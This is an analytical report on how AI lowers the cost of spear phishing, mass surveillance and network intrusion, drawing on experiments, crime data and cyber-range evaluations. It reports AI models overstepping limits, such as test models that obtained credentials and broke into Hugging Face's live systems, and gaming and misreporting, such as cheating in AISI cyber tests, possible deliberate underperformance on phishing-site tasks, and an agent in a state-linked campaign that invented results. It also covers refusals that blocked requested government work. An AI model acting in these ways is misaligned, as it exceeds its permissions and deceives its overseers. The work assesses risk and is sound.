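Most of these experiments measure clicks rather than losses. After clicking, a victim still has to enter a password or approve a payment, and the thief has to get past any second login check and extract the money before a bank stops it. Czybik and colleagues' emails were also exempt from the university's spam filter, though this may not have made much difference, since the university's security systems flagged only one of 3,949 emails in a separate check. But the university had warned its staff that a test was coming, which probably lowered the click rates.

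Losses rise in proportion to the click rate only if the later steps of the fraud succeed as often as before. In a hypothetical campaign with 10,000 recipients, where one click in a hundred ends in a theft, raising the click rate from 4% to 10% would raise the number of thefts from 4 to 10. The increase would be smaller if people who clicked on a personalised email became suspicious at the next step, and there would be hardly any increase if the criminals were already short of ways to move money.

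Czybik and colleagues stress that one compromised account can be enough to get into an organisation. This makes phishing more dangerous, but it also makes personalisation matter less against large organisations. If 100 employees each have an independent 4% chance of clicking, at least one will do so 98% of the time, so a higher click rate can barely raise that chance. With 20 employees, a rise from 4% to 10% lifts the chance of at least one click from 56% to 88%. Cheap spear phishing may therefore change more for small firms and private individuals than for big companies, which have always been valuable enough for criminals to target individually.

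Frequent complaints about a type of crime don't necessarily mean large losses. Phishing and spoofing were among the most common complaints to the FBI in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Yet they aren't among the ten costliest crime types that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists for that year. Investment fraud comes first, at $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, comes second, at $3 billion across 24,768 complaints, or about $120,000 each. Romance and confidence fraud cost $929 million, or about $40,000 per complaint.

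Some of these crimes may well have started with phishing. But much of the money is lost to frauds that depend on trust and often on repeated contact, while most of the experiments test a single email.

### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) is the first of its annual reports to count AI-related complaints separately. It lists 22,364, about 2% of the 1,008,597 complaints the FBI received. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* puts the losses from these AI-related complaints at more than $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost in total. Fake investments accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

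There is no comparable AI figure for 2024, so these numbers can't show a trend. Total complaints rose 17% from 859,532 in 2024, and total losses rose 26%, or about $4.3 billion. Even if none of the AI-related losses would have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of that increase.

That calculation could badly understate AI's role, because the FBI can count only what victims notice and report. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) avoids part of the problem by surveying a representative sample of 5,173 US adults. A coalition including JPMorganChase, AT&T and Meta funded the survey. Six percent said they had lost money to a scam in 2025, which implies about 15 million victims and losses of about $68 billion. Respondents said that 12% of the scams in their households had involved AI or a deepfake, meaning a fake but realistic voice, image or video.

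Only 13% of these scams were reported to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. Reporting rose with the amount lost, from 3% of scams under $125 to 20% of those costing $2,000 or more. A later survey that ASIS International describes found that 15% of victims told federal law enforcement. Official data therefore miss most small frauds, the kind that cheap automation should make more common.

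Gallup's total is also uncertain, because it depends heavily on a few very large losses and only about 300 respondents had been victims themselves. *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026) reports that the victim lost $500 or less in 56% of scams, but the average loss was $5,578. The 12% figure is based on roughly 60 scams.

Even in a larger sample, victims could not always tell whether a fraudster had used AI. They may recognise a cloned voice or a strange video, but a well-written email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect, which suggests that 12% is too low. The figure could also be too high, because people who have read a lot about AI scams may suspect AI in any convincing scam, and some victims may mention AI in a complaint only because the fraudster promised profits from an AI trading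 system.

Detecting every use of AI in fraud would still not show how much victims would have lost without it. If a criminal used a chatbot to polish a message that would have worked anyway, AI was involved but caused no extra loss. Press coverage often ignores this distinction. CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* attributes a surge in fraud to AI and cites a survey in which 17% of consumers had lost money to a digital security breach, a figure that includes losses with no connection to AI. The 2% and 12% figures are best read as poor measurements of how often people notice AI, and neither measures uplift.

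### Cost came before quality

The experiments show more clearly than the crime statistics which level of capability mattered. Better writing alone did little, since GPT-4o's generic email performed no better than an old human template. The models in the 2026 field study did not match a person who spent seven minutes on each email, but they could personalise thousands of emails for the price of a dinner. This low cost supports Carlini's explanation.

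He may even have set the level slightly too high. The field study mainly used versions of Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, which were far from the best models and were all available by January 2025, two months before his essay. Spear phishing by email already didn't require a frontier model.

It is harder to say whether AI has increased the volume of phishing and fraud. Akamai, a security company, reports that detections of online scams doubled from 3.2 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 6.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, and that phishing detections rose 61%. Akamai attributes this to ready-made phishing kits and industrial-scale infrastructure as well as AI (Muncaster, 2026, *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing*). Detections also rise when detectors improve, and Akamai has a commercial interest in reporting more scams because it sells protection against them. We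 would expect this increase if AI had made fraud cheaper, but it would be weak evidence without the experiments.

Stronger models can still add a good deal. The difference between 10.0% and 24.2% in the field study gives a rough idea of how much better personalised emails could become, and a model might eventually do better than a person in a hurry. Stronger models can also build more convincing phishing websites. Malloy and Bissyande (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, asked 40 coding agents to imitate a real site. Many of the weaker models, including all five Llama models, produced nothing usable in five attempts, while some GPT-5-class models produced close copies. Capability did not fully explain the results, because several strong Claude and Gemini models produced working sites that looked little like the original. The researchers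 consider it possible that some did so deliberately. The uplift is smaller than these results suggest, since criminals can already get imitation sites from phishing kits.

Fraudsters probably have the most left to gain from better models in long conversations, where a mistake wastes weeks of work and a success can bring in tens of thousands of dollars. Spear phishing and romance fraud should therefore have separate places in Carlini's ranking. Small models were already capable enough for spear phishing by early 2025. In romance fraud, a model that drafts replies under human supervision already seems useful to criminals, but no experiment has yet shown a model running a scam alone from the first message to the theft.

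## Mass surveillance

Much of surveillance, like the research behind spear phishing, consists of finding out who someone is and what they care about. Governments have long held more information about people than their staff could use, because someone had to read the messages, listen to the calls and notice when two records concerned the same person. Carlini bases his argument about surveillance on this limit. In 1900, a government needed a large team to follow a dissident around. Telephones later let one person monitor many lines, and the internet let one person track almost anyone from a desk. Each step reduced the staff needed per target, but a government still had to consider each target worth part of an employee's salary.

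Collecting the data has become easier still. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) describes how US agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. According to press reports it cites, US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for a database of internet traffic that gains over 100 billion records a day. Even a very large agency's staff could review only a tiny part of those records.

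### The separate jobs

Surveillance combines several tasks, and software became good enough at them at different times. Some don't need a language model. According to Carlini, by March 2025 conventional machine-learning systems could follow one person across thousands of cameras for a day by matching faces or clothing. Speech recognition still made mistakes, but it could turn phone calls into searchable text.

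Reading was harder to automate. According to Just Security, earlier tools typically linked records that shared a name or telephone number, and analysts had to sort the material into categories first. Language models can process reports, transcripts and posts without that sorting.

By 2023 language models could also infer personal traits from what people write online. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) gave models the posts of real Reddit users and asked for details such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95% of the time. People doing the same work would have cost 100 times as much and taken 240 times as long. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that the test covered 520 profiles labelled by hand, and notes that the models only speed up something people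 can already do.

Ranking people for attention is the least certain of these jobs. An analyst can ask a model who in a dataset is likely to join a protest, and the model will produce names, but the list is hard to check because an agency seldom learns what the people it ignored went on to do. A study cited by Just Security found that five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20% to 60%. This overconfidence would mislead an agency that used a model's stated confidence to choose whom to investigate.

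### Linking anonymous accounts to names

The best evidence on matching online accounts to real people comes from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a summary of what each person had written. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

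A second experiment measured how much the method matters at different levels of accuracy. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The system could decline to guess when it was unsure.

| Method | People found if 10% of guesses are wrong | People found if 1% of guesses are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, matching listed attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
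| Similarity search on summaries by a model | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then a model reasoning briefly | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search, then a model reasoning at length | 54.2% | 45.1% |

If an investigator accepts one wrong name in ten, longer reasoning doesn't help, and even the similarity search alone finds a quarter of the people. But an investigator who accepts only one wrong name in a hundred will find very few people with the search alone, and every improvement to the model helps.

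These figures probably overstate how many people a state could identify. Users who link their accounts to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide, and everyone the system looked for was in the pool of candidates. Larger pools also make the task harder. With 10% of guesses wrong, the share of people found fell from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000. The researchers extrapolate to about 27% among 100 million, which is far beyond their data, but even a much lower share would be a large increase over a method that found almost nobody.

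Lermen and colleagues think the models used the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise, but far more cheaply. This supports Carlini's explanation, although he co-wrote the paper, so the support isn't independent. The experiments used models such as GPT-5.2, which came out after his essay. The results fit his guess that mass surveillance needed slightly better models than those of early 2025, but don't rule out that older models could have done it.

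### The cost of reading everything

Suppose a state wants to use an AI model to read everything that 50 million people write or say on the phone. If each person produces roughly 15,000 words a day, or 20,000 tokens (the units in which models process text), the total is a trillion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, reading them costs $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year.

If one human reader could cover 50 people, covering 50 million people would take a million readers. At a hypothetical $100 a day each, they would cost $100 million a day, a thousand times as much as the model. They would also have to skip most of the material, because 50 people produce 750,000 words a day, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

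The ratio of one to 50 is close to a real one. According to Just Security, a US Army programme during the Vietnam War ran about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 files per agent. At that ratio, monitoring 50 million people would require 750,000 agents. The comparison is rough because those agents also infiltrated protest groups and did not read anyone's complete correspondence.

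The price of $0.10 is an assumption, and a stronger model would cost more. At $10 per million tokens, the bill would be $10 million a day, or 20 cents per person. The model would cost as much as the human readers only at $100 per million tokens, so the conclusion holds even if the assumed price is far too low.

Fully investigating each person is much more expensive than reading. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid in early 2026, investigating 50 million people once would cost between $50 million and $200 million. Doing so daily would cost at least $18 billion a year. A state would therefore do better to have a cheap model read everything and use an agent to investigate only the people that model flags.

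### False alarms

Reading everyone's messages is of little use if the model can't pick out the right people. Suppose 5,000 of 50 million people are real targets, such as members of a violent group. A system that detects 99% of them finds 4,950. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags about 50,000 innocent people. Only about 9% of the people it flags are real targets, even though both error rates are low.

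Improving detection would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, because the system already finds nearly all the targets. Cutting false alarms to 0.01% would raise that share to about 50%. Without that reduction, running the system every day would flag 31% of innocent people at least once within a year, if its errors were independent from one day to the next. In practice the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected, but more often.

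Carlini says the authorities may not care about false leads, even though this arithmetic could mean there are too many for mass surveillance to work. He gives the example of Google's automatic scanning of stored files, which led to a police report about a father who had photographed his child for a doctor. He also mentions biased models that already influence bail decisions.

The effect of the screening depends on what an agency does with each flag. One person in 10,000 in the screened population is a target, compared with one in 11 of those flagged. If each flag leads only to a brief check, 275 reviewers who each check eight people a day could finish the list in 25 working days. An AI agent could do a first check of the whole list for $55,000 to $220,000, at $1 to $4 per person. If each flag leads to an arrest, the police arrest ten innocent people for every target.

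Officials who handle flags may also have reasons to trust them too much. Just Security warns of automation bias, the tendency to treat a system's output as correct, and adds that an analyst may fear blame for a missed threat more than for a false alarm. A flagged person may lose an immigration benefit or end up on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge.

False alarms matter less when a government is looking for a larger group. If it is looking for critics, and 500,000 of the 50 million people are critics, the same error rates would make 91% of its flags correct. Carlini's example of enforcing every minor law is a more extreme case. Nearly everyone has sped or littered, so a government looking for any offence would seldom flag an innocent person. A system too inaccurate for finding terrorists could therefore be accurate enough for repression. How capable a model must be for mass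 surveillance depends on how many people its user wants to find and how much error the user will tolerate.

### Surveillance work that has come to light

Much of the public evidence about language models in Chinese surveillance comes from accounts that OpenAI has banned. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes people with apparent links to Chinese government entities who used ChatGPT for surveillance planning, profiling and research on critics. Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT* reports that one user asked for help with project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would search X, Facebook, Reddit and other sites for political, ethnic or religious content. The work was supposedly for a government client, but OpenAI could not verify this. Another user drafted a proposal for a system that would compare the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly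 Muslim minority, with police records and give early warning of their travel.

These users wanted help designing and selling surveillance systems. According to Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project*, the banned accounts did not use OpenAI's models for the monitoring itself. The cases are therefore good evidence of demand for such systems, but only weak evidence of how well they work. OpenAI can see only what happens on its own service, and a security agency has obvious reasons to run the monitoring on models it controls.

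A later case suggests how easily a user can switch models. ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement refine a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. A few weeks later, the user returned with a report indicating that the campaign had gone ahead, probably with Chinese models running on local machines, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). Although this case involved propaganda, a government that wants to read messages could switch models in the same way.

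Carlini noted in March 2025 that the US government had just announced it would use AI to search for "pro-Hamas" students to deport. The plan illustrates the problem with false alarms, because support for a group is a matter of interpretation and a model has to infer it from a student's posts. A government that wants to appear tough may accept error rates that it would not accept in a criminal trial.

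### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Company safety frameworks generally leave surveillance out, so the main attempt to restrict it came through a contract. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked the companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic was willing to adapt its policies but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

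In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive supported AI for lawful foreign intelligence but considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but powerful AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". The Spokesman-Review, citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic agreed to let the National Security Agency use its technology on material collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law, but refused a request that covered bulk commercial data on Americans.

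The Pentagon considered the restriction unnecessary and thought a supplier shouldn't impose it. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal anyway, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In an interview reproduced in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, compared the model to a plane that Boeing sells to the military without telling it where to fly. On this view, military decisions belong to officials who answer to the public, and a company shouldn't be able to overrule them. AFPI, a policy institute that supported the government in court, objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over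 lawful operations".

Both sides could be right about the law, because they mean different things by surveillance. Just Security explains that the government doesn't count purchases of commercial data, or foreign intelligence programmes that also collect Americans' communications, as mass domestic surveillance. A promise to obey the law therefore doesn't rule out the practice that Amodei described.

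The first version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon had the same problem, because it restricted the monitoring of Americans' "private information" and so left out data that anyone can buy. After criticism, the two parties added language that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans through "commercially acquired" personal information, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* warns that the words "intentional" and "deliberate" in the amended text could greatly weaken the prohibition. An agency that analyses a large dataset for another purpose might say that any Americans in it were included by accident.

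On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a separate law by two votes to one. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority reasoned that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it saw as essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court in October, and the case was still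 open in November. Both cases concern how the government treated a supplier, so neither settles whether the government may use AI to analyse data it has bought.

The dispute is most informative about capability where Amodei's two objections differ. He opposed fully autonomous weapons partly because current models were not reliable enough to run them, but on surveillance he argued that AI made it possible and the law allowed too much of it.

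### Refusals and leaks

Human staff are expensive, and Carlini points out that they may also find surveillance work wrong and refuse to continue or tell the press. Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress first reformed the programme and later ended it. Such a leak is less likely when fewer people are involved. If each employee had an independent one in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year, a programme with 1,500 staff would have a 14% chance of at least one leak that year, and one with 275 would have a 3% chance.

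Automation also distances officials from the people they harm. Carlini expects an official to see a count of students deported or threats averted without seeing the individuals. He also expects governments to argue that automated surveillance respects privacy because no human has looked at the data.

Carlini's claim that a ruthless model will never refuse the work needs some qualification. ChatGPT declined to refine the campaign against Japan's prime minister, and Claude's restrictions hindered some government users. But such refusals depend on the developer, and a customer can switch developers. In May 2026, with Anthropic excluded, the Pentagon announced deals with eight other companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". A user with an open-weight model doesn't need any company's agreement. OpenAI says it keeps control of its safeguards and has its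 own security-cleared staff involved in the Pentagon's use of its models. That would preserve some human oversight, but from far fewer people than a traditional surveillance agency employs.

### Law and access to data

More data about a person can help surveillance more than a better model does. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users across film forums, with one guess in ten being wrong. Longer reasoning raised the share of users matched from 5.2% to 8.5%. The amount people had written made a far bigger difference, with the system matching 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A future model might improve on these figures by more than longer reasoning did, but a government can already get more data by buying location records.

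US law limits the government's power to demand some of this data, but it restricts purchases much less. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant to obtain seven days of a person's location history from a phone company. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended that reasoning to shorter periods. Just Security reports that agencies consider these rulings irrelevant to data they purchase. A bill to end such purchases passed the House of Representatives in 2024, but the Senate didn't take it up. Under a 2024 policy, each intelligence agency decides for itself whether a purchased dataset is sensitive enough to need extra protection.

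Congress could close this gap without limiting what models can do. MeriTalk describes bills that would stop the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance or restrict the use of AI for domestic surveillance. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) quotes a former Pentagon official who thinks existing policy is sufficient and sees the dispute with Anthropic as mostly about personalities and politics. If he is right, new rules would change little for the department, since they would prohibit something it says it doesn't do.

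Rules of this kind protect people only where the government obeys the courts. Elsewhere, the cost of hiring enough people to read the collected material has limited surveillance more than such rules have. A cheap model that reads moderately well is enough to remove that cost.

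## Breaking into computer systems

An agent breaking into a company's network has less room for error than a surveillance model, which can misread one message and go on to the next. The agent has to complete a long attack chain: gain a first foothold, learn the network's layout, obtain passwords, move from machine to machine and reach the target data. A phishing email may provide the foothold, but the agent still has to carry out the later steps. When a step fails, it has to notice, work out why and try something else.

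Software makers publish fixes for the flaws they know of, so to break into an organisation that installs updates promptly, an attacker may also need a flaw the maker doesn't know about. Security researchers call this a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. To find one, a model has to work out for itself where a program goes wrong, which takes more than recalling facts from training data.

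*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* places these abilities on a scale. At the bottom, the model helps a person who still directs the attack. In the middle, it finds new flaws on its own, and at the top it carries out a whole intrusion against a well-defended target. Models need not reach these levels in order, because a badly maintained network may have enough known flaws for an agent to take it over without finding a new one. Carlini's ranking covers little more than the bottom of this scale.

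### A simulated intrusion with 32 steps

The best public evidence on whether an AI agent can carry out a whole intrusion comes from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where researchers can test this safely. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones", in which the agent has to steal data from a protected database by completing 32 steps across about 20 machines. A human expert would need about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

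| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | April 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure success rates precisely. Two successes are compatible with a true rate of 3% to 56%, and six with a true rate of 26% to 88%. The table therefore doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5, which completed three of ten attempts when AISI tested it again. The change from no completions to some is better supported, since no model released before 2026 had finished the range. In its seven failed attempts, the first version of Mythos Preview completed about 18 steps on average, so it often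 failed well before the end.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results from a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. The first version never completed the range, but it got stuck in the office network, so its failure was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems.

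AISI also tests models on shorter, separate tasks. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, so AISI had no tasks hard enough to show where the model's reliability would begin to fall.

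By July, finishing "The Last Ones" was no longer rare. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI reported that four publicly released closed-weight models had finished it, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that CAISI (2026) tested jointly with AISI, reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts.

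### Computing power and supporting software

These results depend on how much computing power each attempt can use. AISI allowed recent models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, but GPT-4o only 10 million. An agent uses tokens to read the output of its tools, think about what to do and abandon approaches that fail, so a higher limit gives it more chances to try something else. In the study behind the range, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

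*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a technique for making long attempts possible, in which software condenses the record of an agent's earlier work so that it can continue. Among AISI's shorter tasks, there was only one long task that GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and it solved that task every time once the cap was removed. A developer who reports that a model can't complete an intrusion should therefore also report the token budget.

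*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate of about £65 for a model's full attempt at an intrusion, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026. At that rate, each complete intrusion would cost £325 if the model succeeded two times in ten, and £108 if it succeeded six times in ten. At a hypothetical £50 an hour, 20 hours of an expert's time would cost £1,000. A model could therefore be cheaper than the expert even if it failed most of the time, provided that its failures didn't alert anyone.

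Supporting software can matter as much as the model. Booz Allen, a consulting firm, tested 18 models on a defended network without any such software. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, against 80 for Claude Mythos. When the firm connected Sonnet 5 to hacking tools through software that kept it on task, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which has since revised the ranking, concludes that testing models alone materially understates the risk. The firm benefits from alarming results because it sells a product that defends against such attacks, but its finding fits AISI's. Both suggest that testing a model alone shows only the minimum an attacker could do with it.

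### Networks that fight back

"The Last Ones" is also easier than a real target. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designers planted a route to the database. Nobody watches for intruders, and the agent is not penalized for setting off an alert. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

Active defenders could greatly reduce a model's chance of success. Suppose they have a 2% chance of noticing each step and shut out the intruder whenever they do. A model would then have about a 52% chance of getting through 32 steps unnoticed, so one that finishes the undefended range 60% of the time would succeed only about 31% of the time. If an agent made more noise than a human intruder, it would do worse. The NCSC noted in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange*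 (2026), a set of ranges that other researchers can use, found in June that agents still left warning signs and often struggled in the later stages of an attack.

AISI then built harder ranges with the NCSC's advice. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

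Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate of at least about 74%, so this result is much firmer than the earlier ones. The models also found routes that AISI had not put there, which removes one of the main objections to "The Last Ones". Other objections remain, because no security team was watching, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what public users can do. The NCSC's response is nonetheless titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability*.

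Cheating can also distort such tests, because a model that takes a shortcut may score well without having the skill the test was meant to measure. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But an unexpected route to the data may be just as useful to an attacker as the expected one, so cheating is a bigger problem for tests of particular skills than for "Zero Energy".

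### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Discovering a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. A model may notice that a program mishandles certain input but be unable to use that to take control of the machine. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a clear jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear when models had the same budget.

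Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. But systems of several cooperating agents had also found many flaws without using Mythos Preview. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites one such system, TitanCA, which found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. By contrast, the models that CAISI and AISI compared in July differed sharply in their ability to exploit flaws. On ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, the leading models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

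GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the score probably overstates its ability. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore also tested it on newer flaws, and on real products in which it had to find the flaws itself. Experts supervised the product tests for safety but gave the model no ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took 29 hours to find new flaws in a browser and build a working attack. The tested version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also broke the security of an operating system within 12 hours.

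Astra did less well in a second set of tests, in which Irregular, a security company, gave it 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. Astra's average success rate on longer attack scenarios was 59%, up from its predecessor's 27%. On tasks that tested single skills, it succeeded every time at attacking networks but only 52% of the time at avoiding detection, the skill that "Zero Energy" tests least.

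OpenAI concluded that Astra could exploit new flaws in "many" well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular's results are compatible with this, because a model can break some well-protected products and fail against others. They also show that the top of the scale covers a range of abilities. A model may be able to defeat one popular browser well before it can break into any target an attacker chooses.

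### How developers responded

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of two danger levels in its safety framework, in February 2026. The rating roughly means that a model removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards that came with this rating: training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatic filters, and monitoring to find and stop abusers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April with similar safeguards.

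That same month, Anthropic instead gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. They could use it to secure their own software through the Project Glasswing programme. The two models had scored two and three out of ten on "The Last Ones" in AISI's first tests, so results on that range alone can't explain why one company released its model and the other restricted access. More plausible reasons are Mythos Preview's lead in exploiting flaws and the companies' different judgements about how well safeguards would work.

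The separation between public and restricted models continued in June, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5, which it offers by invitation for defensive work, and Fable 5, which is generally available. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Fable 5 has safety filters that Mythos 5 lacks. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the US Commerce Department briefly imposed a stricter limit that month, requiring licences before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models, and that Anthropic disabled both for everyone because it couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones.

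An accident in July showed that a model could do harm before its release to customers. Several OpenAI models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that the company believed was isolated. They obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment and object to saying that the models went rogue. Either way, the models carried out a real intrusion that nobody had asked for. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards.

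Astra was not involved, but OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out the higher level, "Critical", for that model. It delayed parts of Astra's development, confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past the filters and monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that stricter safeguards can also hinder defenders by blocking legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

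### Intrusions by criminals and states

Attackers were using models for intrusion well before any model could finish a cyber range. In 2025 a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations within a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. According to Jackson and colleagues, the agent searched for vulnerable systems, got into networks and wrote the ransom notes, but the criminal remained heavily involved in directing it. This is the bottom level of the scale, and the uplift was probably large, because the criminal seems to have lacked the skills to do the work alone.

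In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a more automated campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group misled Anthropic's coding agent about the purpose of the work and had it attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in for a small number of decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The agent also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check them.

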